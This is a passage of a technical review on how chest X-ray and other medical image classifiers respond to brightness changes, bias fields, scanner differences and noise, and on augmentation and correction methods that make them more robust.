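### Global intensity changes in chest X-rays

Experiments on chest X-rays more often change the brightness of the whole image. Islam, Li and Glocker (2023), in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, trained networks to detect 14 findings in X-rays from CheXpert. They tested the networks on 38,240 other CheXpert images and about 55,000 from MIMIC-CXR, a separate collection. They varied the gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur of the images, at up to six levels of severity.

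The AUROC hardly changed in most cases. On unaltered CheXpert images, it was about 0.87 both for pleural effusion and for recognising images with no finding. But at a fixed threshold, the true positive rate (the share of patients with a finding whom the network flags) and the false positive rate (the same share among patients without the finding) did change.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pleural effusion, and a classifier flags 80 of them along with 90 of the 900 others. A brightness change then raises all the scores, and the classifier flags 90 patients with effusion and 180 without, doubling the number of false alarms. The AUROC may not change, because both results can lie on the same ROC curve.

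The size of the shift depended on the network and the finding. The two vision transformers were more stable than the two convolutional networks, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-34. However, a standard vision transformer trained from scratch was much less robust than one first trained on everyday photographs, so its stability came at least partly from that earlier training.

Islam and colleagues saw similar shifts in both collections. They also found that the shifts could differ between groups of patients, so an acceptable average might hide a larger change for one group.

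A bias field could cause the same kind of threshold problem if it moved most scores in one direction. It might also change the order of patients' scores and so lower the AUROC, which a global change rarely does. A global brightness test alters every image in the same way, while real residual fields vary between machines and even between exposures, so some patients' scores might rise while others fall. The stress tests can't show how large that effect would be.

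### Benchmarks for multimodal models

Two newer benchmarks test models that combine images with text. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) introduces MediMeta-C, which was made by altering five kinds of medical image. The alterations are two types of noise, two types of blur, pixelation, and changes in brightness and contrast, each at five strengths. None of them varies brightness smoothly across an image.

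The chest X-rays appear to be the same children's images that Tian and colleagues attacked, since the three parts of the collection add up to 5,856 and the test set has 624. The models had to choose between normal, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia. These are their accuracies, with the altered results averaged over the five strengths:

| Model | Unaltered | Brightness changes | Contrast changes |
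|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.7% |
| MedCLIP | 41.0% | 40.8% | 40.2% |
| BioMedCLIP | 37.5% | 37.5% | 38.3% |
| UniMedCLIP | 37.5% | 37.5% | 36.7% |
| RobustMedCLIP | 60.9% | 53.3% | 47.4% |

The first four models look very robust because they had almost no accuracy to lose. Of the 624 test images, 234 (exactly 37.5%) are normal, so a program that always answered "normal" would score 37.5% however much anyone altered the images. Three of the models got that score on unaltered images, so they were probably answering "normal" nearly every time.

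RobustMedCLIP is more informative. Imam and colleagues made it by tuning BioMedCLIP on a tenth of the unaltered training images. Its accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points under brightness changes and 13.5 under contrast changes. On MedMNIST-C, a similar benchmark with smaller images, its accuracy rose by 1.1 points under brightness changes and again fell by 13.5 under contrast changes. The paper doesn't report AUROC, so the model could have become worse at recognising disease or just started to favour one label.

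Even RobustMedCLIP starts from a low accuracy of 60.9%, although its three-label task is harder than the two-label task on which Tian and colleagues' networks reached about 88%. The accuracy it loses is a poor guide to how much a classifier built specifically for chest X-rays would lose.

*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 multimodal language models on 24,894 multiple-choice questions about seven types of medical image. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. The benchmark contains 18 kinds of degradation, each at a mild and a severe level. Three radiologists set the mild level to leave the signs needed for a diagnosis intact, and the severe level to make a diagnosis difficult but still possible.

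MedQ-Deg does include a bias field, but only for MRI. The X-rays get global changes in brightness, exposure and contrast instead. Averaged over all models, image types and both strengths, accuracy fell by these amounts:

| Type of degradation | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brightness, exposure and contrast | 2.0 points |
| Low resolution and blur | 3.0 points |
| Noise | 3.2 points |
| Rotation and movement | 4.6 points |
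| Artefacts specific to one type of image | 5.4 points |

The MRI bias field belongs to the last group, but it accounts for only 936 of that group's 5,322 questions. The rest involve other problems, such as missing data in CT scans and dark spots on microscope slides, so the 5.4-point figure is weak evidence about bias fields. The 2.0-point figure for intensity changes also covers six types of image besides X-rays.

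Accuracy fell much more under severe degradation than under mild degradation, which an average over the two levels does not show. Across all types of degradation, GPT-5's accuracy was 70.3% on the original images, 69.1% at the mild level and 64.3% at the severe level. If bias fields behave similarly, a clinic might lose almost no accuracy with well-calibrated equipment but a substantial amount with a misplaced detector.

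Liu and colleagues also asked each question ten times and measured confidence by how consistent the answers were. Confidence stayed high as accuracy fell, so a model that gives the same answer every time may still be wrong because of poor image quality.

On 2,000 questions about images with real degradation, the models ranked in nearly the same order as on the simulated images. This supports using the benchmark to compare models. It doesn't establish that the simulations show the right size of accuracy loss, or that the order would be the same for bias fields in X-rays.

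A model can pass every test of global intensity changes and still be vulnerable to a bias field. For example, a program could replace each pixel value with its rank, from darkest to brightest, before running a classifier. Apart from the effects of rounding and clipping, raising the brightness, stretching the contrast or applying a gamma curve doesn't change these ranks, so the classifier receives the same image and loses no accuracy.

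A bias field can change the order of pixels by brightness, so the classifier would receive a different image. Conversely, a network that relies on the average brightness of the whole image would fail the global tests but tolerate a field that leaves the average unchanged.

### Changing the make of X-ray machine

Real equipment produces real bias fields, along with many other differences. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, used a collection of 24,959 chest X-rays from a large hospital in Brazil. They trained DenseNet-121 classifiers to detect conditions related to an enlarged heart, using images from one manufacturer at a time. The dataset identifies the two manufacturers only as 3 and 5. These are the average AUROCs over ten runs:

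| | Tested on manufacturer 3 | Tested on manufacturer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on manufacturer 3 | 0.898 | 0.880 |
| Trained on manufacturer 5 | 0.801 | 0.917 |

When tested on the other manufacturer's images, the first classifier's accuracy fell by 0.018 and the second's by 0.116. Standard deviations between runs ranged from 0.030 to 0.071. The smaller loss could easily be due to chance. The larger one is probably real, since it is about 3.6 times its standard error if the ten runs count as independent.

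These losses come from comparing results on different patients, and one manufacturer's test images may be harder to classify. Comparing the two classifiers on the same images avoids this problem. On images from manufacturer 3, the classifier trained on manufacturer 5's images scored 0.097 lower than the one trained on manufacturer 3's. On images from manufacturer 5, the classifier trained on manufacturer 3's images scored 0.037 lower. Unfamiliar equipment is still a disadvantage in both cases, but the two losses differ by less.

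Guo and colleagues applied z-score normalisation to all the images. If they normalised each image separately, a constant difference in brightness or contrast can't explain the remaining loss. A bias field could explain it, but so could differences in sharpness, noise or tone curves.

The manufacturers' software is particularly hard to separate from the hardware, because its details are usually secret. Guo and colleagues suggest that differences in the beam's energy, dose and angle may also be causes. Energy and angle both influence the heel effect, but the team didn't measure how uneven the images were.

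The patients may differ too. Suppose one manufacturer's machines are in a clinic where most hearts are either clearly normal or very large, while the other's are in a ward with many borderline cases. Any classifier would do worse on the ward's images, even if the machines were identical. Comparing two classifiers on the same images solves that problem, but one trained only in the clinic would have been trained on fewer borderline hearts, so some of its disadvantage would come from its training patients rather than the equipment.

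Stammel and colleagues reduced this problem by matching patients' ages and the share with pneumonia, but performance still fell substantially in one direction. Equipment and processing therefore seem to matter, although patients can differ in other ways, such as how sick they are.

Bias fields could also cause a loss greater than the study's 0.116. Both manufacturers' images may have had similar fields, or fields too weak to matter, in which case the study didn't measure the effect of a strong one. Other differences between the machines may also have partly offset the effect of a bias field.

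A cleaner comparison would use images from a single machine shortly before and after recalibration, so that the residual field changed while the software and the mix of patients stayed roughly the same. In tests by Li and colleagues, recalibration removed a few percentage points of unevenness from two detectors, so the change would be modest. The study would need many patients, because each person normally has only one X-ray and the two groups would never be identical.

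The same team tested scanner changes for MRI and CT. The average loss was 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-rays and 0.02 for CT. The X-ray average comes from a single hospital and one diagnostic task, so the ranking is tentative. MRI images usually contain a bias field, but the contrast between tissues also depends heavily on the scanner's settings, and the team didn't separate the two effects.

### Lower doses and extra noise

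Some changes in image quality have very little effect. In *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence*, Erenstein, Krijnen and colleagues (2025) tested whether X-ray classifiers would still work if hospitals used less radiation, which makes images noisier. They measured the noise on a test object shaped like a human chest, then added similar noise to MIMIC-CXR images to simulate dose cuts of 50% and 75%.

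They trained separate networks, all based on EfficientNetB4, for seven findings and two image sizes. Across the 28 comparisons with the original images, the average change in AUROC was about 0.004. The largest change was a drop from 0.777 to 0.760 for pneumonia, at a 75% cut and the larger image size. Six of the changes were statistically significant, and two of those were improvements.

One reason for this resilience is that the networks received small images, at most 254 by 305 pixels. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which removes much of the noise. The team's measurements of image quality imply that shrinking the images to 254 by 305 pixels reduced the added noise to roughly a seventh or an eighth of what it was.

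Shrinking an image doesn't remove a bias field. The simulation also restored each image's original range of grey values, so it excluded changes in brightness by design. The study is good evidence that moderate noise does little harm to these networks, but it provides almost no information about the effect of uneven brightness.

Strong enough noise can still cause serious errors. *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation* (Jiu, Nijjer and colleagues, 2025) tested chest X-rays with added quantum noise, which comes from random variation in the number of X-ray photons that reach each pixel, and electronic noise, which comes from the detector's circuits. The classifiers had to distinguish pairs of diseases in images from ChestX-ray14.

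Quantum noise lowered the AUROC by 0.355 for distinguishing pneumothorax (air around the lung) from atelectasis. The classifiers were more resilient overall than networks that outline organs. Severe electronic noise reduced the Dice score for lung outlines by 0.843, making the outlines almost useless.

Comparing the doses helps reconcile the two noise studies. When a pixel receives $N$ photons on average, the random variation is about $\sqrt{N}$, or $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the signal. A 75% cut in dose therefore doubles the relative noise. Jiu and colleagues simulated doses from 1,000 photons per pixel, which they describe as a realistic low dose, down to 10. Over that range, the relative noise rises tenfold, from about 3% to 32%. They describe the highest noise levels as stress tests, not as models of routine X-rays.

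The dose study also shows a difference in AUROC between X-ray views, which was not simulated. At the original dose and larger image size, the AUROC for an enlarged heart was 0.859 on images taken from back to front (PA) and 0.681 on images taken from front to back (AP). Across all findings, doses and image sizes, the gap between the two views averaged 0.087, far more than the average effect of cutting the dose.

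AP images are often taken at the bedside, where strong residual fields are probably most common. But Erenstein and colleagues found many other differences between AP and PA images. Among 100 randomly chosen images of each type, tubes or wires were visible in 73 AP images and 13 PA images. Problems such as poor positioning or missing anatomy affected 52 AP images and 15 PA images. The AP patients were also older. Uneven brightness may contribute to the gap, but these other differences could explain it without any bias field.

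### Comparison of the measured losses

The studies used different tasks and measures, so the drops in performance they report can't be compared directly. For example, a fall of 0.02 in AUROC isn't equivalent to losing two percentage points of accuracy.

| Study | Change | Dataset | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mielcarz and colleagues | Multiplicative bias field, $\lambda$ from 0.6 to 1.4 | Brain MRI from 95 patients | Five 3D encoders | CKA fell as the field became stronger; no measure of diagnostic accuracy |
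| Islam and colleagues | Global gamma, contrast and brightness changes, up to six levels | CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR | Two convolutional networks and two transformers | AUROC mostly stable; true and false positive rates shifted |
| Imam and colleagues | Global brightness changes, five levels | MediMeta-C chest X-rays | RobustMedCLIP | 7.6 points of accuracy |
| Imam and colleagues | Global contrast changes, five levels | MediMeta-C chest X-rays | RobustMedCLIP | 13.5 points of accuracy |
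| Liu and colleagues | Global brightness, exposure and contrast changes, two levels | MedQ-Deg, seven image types | 40 multimodal models | 2.0 points of accuracy on average |
| Guo and colleagues | Manufacturer 3 to manufacturer 5 | Brazilian chest X-rays | DenseNet-121 | 0.018 AUROC |
| Guo and colleagues | Manufacturer 5 to manufacturer 3 | Brazilian chest X-rays | DenseNet-121 | 0.116 AUROC |
| Erenstein and colleagues | Noise simulating dose cuts of 50% and 75% | MIMIC-CXR | EfficientNetB4 | Average change of 0.004 AUROC in either direction; largest loss 0.017 |
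| Jiu and colleagues | Quantum noise, from 1,000 down to 10 photons per pixel | ChestX-ray14 | Convolutional networks | 0.355 AUROC for pneumothorax against atelectasis |

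## Training classifiers to tolerate bias fields

A developer can train a classifier to tolerate uneven brightness by adding it to the training images. Each time an X-ray is used in training, the software multiplies it by a different smooth field but keeps the diagnosis the same, so relying on the field does little to improve the network's predictions. Training on altered copies of images so that the network learns to ignore the alteration is called augmentation.

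Nobody appears to have published a study that trained an X-ray classifier on bias fields and then tested it on them. Tian and colleagues attacked ordinary networks but did not retrain them. The available evidence comes from MRI segmentation and from X-ray classifiers trained on noise or global intensity changes.

Ordinary augmentation doesn't reproduce bias fields. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023) gives a typical routine for chest X-rays: flip, crop and slightly rotate the image, shift its brightness by up to 10% of the full range, and multiply its contrast by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. Both intensity changes apply the same adjustment to every pixel, whereas a bias field varies across the image.

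### Random fields from standard software

The easiest method is to draw a field at random. Two open-source Python libraries for medical imaging, TorchIO and MONAI, each have a function for this. Their documentation describes it as simulating an MRI artefact, but it runs on any image.

In version 1 of TorchIO, the logarithm of the field is a polynomial:

$$B(x,y)=\exp\Big(\sum_{j+k\le 3} a_{jk}\,x^j y^k\Big)$$

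The coordinates $x$ and $y$ run from −1 to 1 across the image. The library draws each coefficient $a_{jk}$ at random between −0.5 and 0.5. The exponential keeps the field positive. The code is written for 3D scans, but only these ten terms remain for a single 2D image.

Suppose that only three coefficients differ from zero, and that $\log B = -0.10x + 0.04y - 0.05x^2$. Tissue with a true value of 100 then has these values:

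| | Left edge | Centre | Right edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 109 | 104 | 90 |
| Middle | 105 | 100 | 86 |
| Bottom | 101 | 96 | 83 |

The right edge loses more than the left edge gains, as with the heel effect. At mid-height, the right edge has 82% of the left edge's value.

Most of TorchIO's default fields are much stronger than this one. The difference in brightness between the two sides at mid-height depends on $2(a_{10}+a_{30})$. Given the range of the coefficients, half of all fields make one side at least 1.8 times as bright as the other, and roughly two-thirds exceed the 33% gradient that Li and colleagues measured with a reversed detector.

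Version 2 instead draws a coarse grid of random values, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image and takes the exponential, according to TorchIO's *BiasField* page. With the default settings, an image 224 pixels wide gets five or six random values along each side. Half the time, neighbouring values differ by a factor of at least 1.6. This produces light and dark patches, whereas an X-ray tube mostly produces a gradual slope in brightness. A grid with fewer values would come closer to that slope.

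TorchIO's *Migrating from v1 to v2* explains that many renamed functions do nothing until the user sets a range, but the bias field still applies with its default values. Users could therefore easily overlook the upgrade, and two studies that both report "TorchIO's default bias field" may have used quite different fields across versions.

MONAI's defaults are gentler. Version 1.0.1 builds its fields from Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves that stay between −1 and 1, with coefficients between 0 and 0.1. It alters only one image in ten. Half of its fields make one side of the image at least 1.16 times as bright as the other at mid-height, and the largest possible ratio at that height is about 1.5.

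However, none of the default coefficients is negative, so the fields have a preferred direction. The same corner of the image is always the brightest, and about 96% of the fields slope the same way along the first axis at mid-height. A network could learn to tolerate that slope and still fail on the opposite one. Drawing the coefficients from −0.1 to 0.1 would remove this asymmetry, as would randomly flipping the images after applying the field.

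For two-dimensional images, the code also omits every term that depends only on the second axis, so it never produces a plain slope along that axis, though a rotated detector might well do so. It can produce slopes along the second axis only in combination with changes along the first, and in the logarithm of the field, these slopes average to zero across the image.

*Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) recommends applying the bias field before adding noise, because the noise level would otherwise vary across the image. In an X-ray, however, the noise does vary. If one edge of the detector receives 64% as many photons as the other, its noise is 25% larger relative to the signal. Multiplying a finished image by a field scales the signal and the noise equally, so it can't reproduce this difference.

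A more realistic simulation for X-rays would start with the data before the logarithm is applied. Few developers have those data, since public collections normally hold processed images. The next best option is to add a smooth field to the finished image and weaken it in the darkest and lightest areas, where the tone curve is nearly flat. Neither library's bias field function does this.

### Augmentation matched to the type of image

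Training on random fields is one example of a broader strategy, in which developers list the faults a particular kind of equipment produces and train on imitations of them. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) does this for 12 datasets covering nine kinds of medical image. Its corruptions for X-rays are image compression, pixelation, four types of noise, blur, and changes in brightness, contrast and gamma, each at five strengths. During training, the software picks one of these corruptions at random, or none, and then picks its strength.

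The researchers trained a small convolutional network, ResNet18, and measured its AUROC on corrupted test images. For comparison, they trained it with RandAugment, which applies changes such as sharpening and colour shifts regardless of the type of image.

The matched method went through two tests. In one, the network trained on all the corruptions that it would later face. In the other, the team divided the corruptions into categories (digital, noise, blur, colour and a category specific to the type of image) and tested the network on categories that were missing from its training. These are the averages over three runs:

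| Training | Pneumonia X-rays | X-rays with 14 findings | All 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 84.7% | 66.2% | 84.1% |
| RandAugment | +8.7 points | +3.2 points | +3.9 points |
| Matched, tested category held out | +7.9 points | +4.7 points | +4.0 points |
| Matched, tested corruptions included | +12.6 points | +10.1 points | +9.2 points |

On the pneumonia X-rays, the gain fell from 12.6 to 7.9 points when the network had not trained on the tested category. The remaining gain was slightly smaller than the gain from RandAugment, which requires no knowledge of X-rays. On the X-rays with 14 findings, the gain fell by more than half.

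So other augmentation may give a network some protection against bias fields it has never trained on, but probably much less than training on the right fields would. Even the held-out figures may overstate this protection. Brightness and contrast were in one category and gamma in another, so a network tested on gamma had already trained on two closely related changes. All three changes are global. Nothing in the X-ray set varies brightness smoothly from one side of the image to the other, so the experiment can't show whether training on global changes helps with bias fields.

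The same gap exists for microscope images. Di Salvo and colleagues say that uneven illumination is a frequent problem in these images, but they simulate it by changing the brightness and contrast of the whole image.

Robustness also depends on the choice of network. In networks trained without augmentation, corrupting the images lowered the average balanced accuracy over the 12 datasets from 79.8% to 59.4% for DenseNet121, but only from 78.9% to 72.0% for a vision transformer. Islam and colleagues also found transformers more stable on chest X-rays.

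Augmentation can have a much larger effect when the training images look very different from real ones. *FleXray* (2026) describes a network that outlines anatomy in X-rays and learns from computer-rendered images. On 1,458 real X-rays from eight collections, its average Dice score was 0.353 without augmentation. Randomly varying how strongly each tissue absorbs X-rays raised the score to 0.438, and also inverting black and white raised it to 0.650. The full set of augmentations raised it to 0.870, but this last step added several changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

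### Searching for the hardest field

Many random fields barely change a network's output, so training on them wastes time. Adversarial augmentation instead searches for a field that the network currently handles badly, then trains on that. The search is much the same kind as in the attack by Tian and colleagues.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation*, wrote the method as a contest between two searches:

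$$\min_\theta\,\max_c\; D\big(f_\theta(X),\,f_\theta(X\cdot B_c)\big)\qquad\text{with } B_c>0 \text{ and } |B_c-1|\le\alpha$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $X$ is the image, $B_c$ is the field, and $D$ measures how much the network's output on the altered image differs from its output on the original. The inner search looks for the field that maximizes this difference, and the outer search adjusts the weights to reduce it.

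The numbers $c$ set the logarithm of the field at 16 control points in a 4 by 4 grid. A smooth curve (a B-spline) fills in the values between them. The limit $\alpha$ is 0.3, so the field can darken or brighten any pixel by at most 30%.

For each training image, the algorithm starts with random control points, calculates which way to move them to increase $D$, and takes one step in that direction. It then scales the field to stay within the limit and trains the network on the result. Chen and colleagues found that one step was enough. Using only one also reduces computation, because each step requires an extra forward and backward pass through the network.

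The method would work in much the same way for a classifier. A common choice for $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. Suppose a network gives an X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.80, and one field changes the score to 0.78 while another changes it to 0.50. The divergence is about 0.001 for the first field and 0.19 for the second, so the search would select the second and training would focus on it.

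The search never uses the correct diagnosis, so the method can also learn from unlabelled images. But if the network misclassifies the original image, this part of the training only makes it consistently wrong. The usual training on labelled images has to correct the error.

The team tested the method on MRI scans of the heart, where the network had to outline the muscle of the left ventricle. In one experiment, it learned from one or three labelled patients. In another, it learned only from people with healthy hearts, and the test included four groups of patients with heart disease. These are the average Dice scores:

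| Training | One labelled patient | Three labelled patients | Healthy hearts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.293 | 0.544 | not reported |
| Standard random changes | 0.560 | 0.796 | 0.841 |
| Random bias fields | not reported | not reported | 0.852 |
| Standard changes and adversarial noise | 0.570 | 0.811 | 0.853 |
| Standard changes and adversarial bias fields | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.868 |

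The standard changes already included global brightness and contrast, so the bias fields contributed something beyond these. The adversarial search seems to account for a little over half of the improvement from 0.841 to 0.868, and random fields for the rest. This comparison used 84 people and one task, so the advantage of searching could easily be smaller elsewhere. Some of the improvement also comes from the choice of $D$, since the adversarial fields scored 0.859 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence alone and 0.868 with an added penalty for shifted outlines.

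The network performed better on unfamiliar patients, but these results don't measure its resistance to bias fields. The team ran a correction program on all the scans beforehand, which should have removed most of the natural unevenness, and the table includes no scores for test scans with new bias fields. Chen and colleagues suggest that varied brightness pushes the network to rely on shape. That could help an X-ray classifier too, although many signs of lung disease are hazy areas without a clear shape.

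### Noise and contrast training on X-rays

Two recent studies trained X-ray classifiers on altered images, though neither used bias fields. In the first, *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested whether one network can withstand both adversarial noise and an ordinary change in the images. They used 6,432 chest X-rays labelled as COVID-19, pneumonia or normal, along with mammograms and lung ultrasound.

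Their method gives the network three versions of each image: the original, one with altered contrast, and one with adversarial noise. It trains the network to classify the noisy version correctly and penalises differences between its predictions for the three versions. They compared it with six other methods, including training with adversarial noise alone and with contrast changes alone.

Each kind of training mainly protected against the kind of change it used. On X-rays, networks trained only with adversarial noise were still sensitive to higher contrast. The two methods that trained on contrast changes without noise gave the best results on contrast, but were less resistant to adversarial noise than the combined method. The combined method did fairly well on both, although networks trained on noise alone were 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate against the strongest attacks.

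This suggests that general adversarial training may not also protect classifiers against bias fields, since pixel noise and smooth shading are very different changes to an image. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used the same kind of contrast change in training and testing, so their study is more like the easier of the two tests in MedMNIST-C.

The second study, *Cracks in Embeddings* (Mansur, Yadav and Mishra, 2026), kept the main network fixed. It tested four encoders built on the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). These encoders learn without labels by predicting a summary of the hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. Three, CheXWorld, X-WIN and RadJEPA, learned from medical images, and the fourth, I-JEPA, learned from everyday photographs.

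The team froze each encoder and trained a small network, called the head, on top of it to recognise 14 findings in 78,468 chest X-rays. They then altered test images with two adversarial attacks, random noise, and global changes in brightness and contrast. AUROC fell most, from 0.65 to 0.53, when one of the attacks targeted I-JEPA.

They tried two remedies. In one, they continued training the head on both clean and altered images, with a penalty if the two versions of an image produced different internal numbers. At the strongest settings, this raised I-JEPA's average AUROC over the five tests from 0.58 to 0.68. The average rose by 0.08 for CheXWorld and by 0.02 for each of the other two models.

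The other remedy was a codebook. It divides the image into a grid, describes each position with a list of numbers, and matches each list to the nearest of 128 standard lists. This rounding was meant to remove small disturbances. The codebook head was trained only on clean images.

The brightness test is the closest to a bias field, since it multiplies the pixels, although by the same factor everywhere. These are the AUROCs at the strongest setting, a factor of 2.2:

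| Encoder | Original head, clean | Original head, brighter | Retrained head, brighter | Codebook, clean | Codebook, brighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXWorld | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| X-WIN | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| RadJEPA | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| I-JEPA | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Training on altered images helped less against brightness than its averages suggest, and it did not help RadJEPA at all. The frozen encoder may have discarded the necessary information before it reached the head. Clipping may also be a reason. If the software cuts off values above the maximum, multiplying brightness by 2.2 turns everything above 45% of the scale pure white, and training cannot recover the lost detail.

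The codebook made the classifiers more fragile relative to their clean scores. Averaged over the five tests, AUROC fell by 0.06 to 0.15 from its clean value, a larger percentage drop than with the original head for every encoder. But with CheXWorld and RadJEPA, the codebook scored higher on the brightened images than either of the other heads. It also reads the encoder's output in more spatial detail, which may explain its high clean score with CheXWorld.

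The benefit of retraining is uncertain too. After retraining, I-JEPA scored 0.70 on attacked images, higher than the original head's 0.65 on clean ones, so the extra training must have improved more than robustness. The original head may have been poor, since a plain linear classifier on I-JEPA's output reached 0.75 on clean images. A fair comparison would give another head the same amount of extra training on clean images alone, but Mansur and colleagues report no such control. They also tested the original head on 1,000 images and the codebook on 3,000, so small differences between the two sets of scores mean little.

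The random starting point affected one encoder, CheXWorld. Its average over three repeats of the retraining was 0.58 instead of 0.62, which halves its apparent gain.

### How strong the training fields should be

Whichever method a developer chooses, someone has to set the strength of the fields. The existing recipes disagree widely. The ratios below follow from the default or published settings, except for the last row, which comes from the measurements by Li and colleagues:

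| Source of the field | Shape | Ratio of brighter to darker area |
|---|---|---|
| TorchIO, version 1 | Polynomial of degree 3 | At least 1.8 between opposite sides in half of the fields |
| TorchIO, version 2 | Coarse random grid | At least 1.6 between neighbouring grid points half the time |
| MONAI, version 1.0.1 | Legendre polynomials | At least 1.16 between opposite sides in half of the fields |
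| Chen and colleagues | 4 by 4 grid, adversarial | At most 1.86 anywhere in the image |
| Reversed X-ray detector | Slope | About 1.4 to 1.5 between opposite edges |

Bias fields added during training need to be strong enough to prepare the network for a misplaced detector, but fields that are too strong can erase signs of disease. For example, a factor of 1.8 turns a pixel value of 200 into 360, above the 8-bit maximum of 255, and a faint opacity there disappears if the software clips the values. The image is still labeled "pneumonia", so the network learns to report a disease that the image no longer shows, perhaps from irrelevant clues.

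Chen and colleagues' method has a similar problem if $\alpha$ is too large. It trains the classifier to give the same answer before and after the image is changed, which is only reasonable if a perfect reader could still give that answer from the changed image.

*Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* describes a method that is easier to control. The software generates a smooth random pattern with values between 0 and 1, then draws the maximum drop in brightness from a range that the developer chooses. The paper describes unevenness of 10 to 20% as common in MRI. For X-rays, the range could run from zero, which keeps some images unaltered, to about 35%, just above the worst field that Li and colleagues found. Most of the patterns should be brightness gradients in varying directions.

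A clinician can check the upper limit. When Phillips and colleagues added artificial glare and other changes to chest X-rays, a physician verified that the images were still good enough for diagnosis. None of the bias field recipes above includes such a check on X-rays.

### The cost on ordinary images

Training on altered images can make a network worse on normal ones, because part of its capacity goes to cases that may rarely occur. In the X-ray experiments of Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, no method that trained on adversarial noise reduced accuracy on clean images. On ultrasound, both the combined method and training on noise alone reduced it. On mammograms, three of the methods that trained on contrast changes gave more reliable probabilities at high contrast but less reliable ones for clean images.

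In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the Dice score for healthy hearts, the group the network had trained on, was 0.912 after training with adversarial bias fields and 0.911 without them, so the fields did not reduce accuracy on that group. Those scans had been bias-corrected, so they are a reasonable stand-in for clean images.

The other studies report less about performance on clean images. Di Salvo and colleagues give the gains from augmentation only for corrupted images. Mansur and colleagues don't list AUROCs on clean images after retraining, though they observe that neither of their remedies reliably helps when labels are scarce. How much performance on clean images an X-ray classifier would lose by training on moderate bias fields is therefore unknown, but these results suggest that the loss would be small.

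Even a small loss of accuracy on ordinary images could outweigh the gain from augmentation. Suppose that augmentation lowers accuracy by 0.5 percentage points on ordinary images and raises it by 10 points on images with a strong bias field. It then raises overall accuracy only if more than about 5% of images have such a field, and nobody has measured that share. The share is probably higher for bedside X-rays than for those from a fixed stand, so a hospital might reasonably want different classifiers, or at least separate tests, for the two.

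### Whether augmentation removes a false cue

Random fields make a bedside machine's brightness pattern less reliable as a sign of disease, but they don't necessarily eliminate the cue.

Suppose that every bedside image is 22% brighter on one side, a difference of 0.2 in natural logarithms, while wall-stand images are even. A network can then tell the two machines apart perfectly from the slope alone. Augmentation adds a random slope to every image, drawn uniformly between two limits. The slope now separates the machines less well:

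| Largest random slope, in logarithms | Same slope as a ratio between the sides | AUROC for telling the machines apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 1.49 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.60 |

The cue still has considerable value when the slopes are as strong as the worst that Li and colleagues measured. Reducing that value to 0.60 requires fields far stronger than any they found, which brings back the problem of lost evidence. In practice, the network might stop using a weakened cue if the lungs provide better information. But the augmentation stops when the classifier goes into use, and the cue returns at full strength, so even a slight dependence on it could affect the scores.

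Penalising a network for changing its answer when an image is altered should work better than training on random fields alone. The methods of Chen, Martínez-Martínez and Mansur and their colleagues all compare the network's responses to an image and an altered copy. If the alteration is a slope, a network that uses the slope will respond differently to the two images and be penalised more. The penalty covers only the kinds of field used in training. A network trained with MONAI's default function could still use a plain slope along the second axis, because the function never produces one.

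Augmentation can also create a misleading cue. Developers sometimes balance a training set by adding altered copies of images from the rarer class. If pneumonia is the rarer class and only its images receive random fields, uneven brightness becomes a sign of pneumonia. The fields therefore have to be independent of the diagnosis.

Generic augmentation does not reliably hide which dataset an image came from. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025), a study of chest X-rays, cites earlier work by Liu and He in which random crops and other standard augmentation made networks better at identifying an image's dataset.

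The reversed test that Juodelyte and colleagues used for other artificial cues could show whether bias field augmentation removes the cue or only weakens it. Researchers would train one classifier with random bias fields and another without, then test both with the cue moved from sick patients' images to healthy patients' images. If the first classifier's AUROC stayed the same after the move, the augmentation would have removed the cue. If it fell, but by less than the second classifier's, the augmentation would only have weakened the cue.

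## Removing the bias field before classification

Developers can try to remove a bias field from an X-ray before classification instead of training the classifier to tolerate it. In retrospective correction, software estimates the field from the finished image alone, then divides the image by the field, or subtracts the field if the image is logarithmic. This is harder than flat-field correction, which uses a separate exposure without a patient. The patient's body also causes smooth changes in brightness, and a single image doesn't contain enough information to separate these from those caused by the equipment.

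### Two explanations for the same pixels

Suppose two patients' X-rays have identical pixel values down the right lung. Patient A's lung is healthy, but the machine makes the bottom of the image brighter. Patient B's machine is perfectly even, but a pleural effusion makes the lung gradually whiter towards the bottom.

| | Top | Upper | Middle | Lower | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values in both images | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 120 |
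| Patient A: true values | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Patient A: bias field | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
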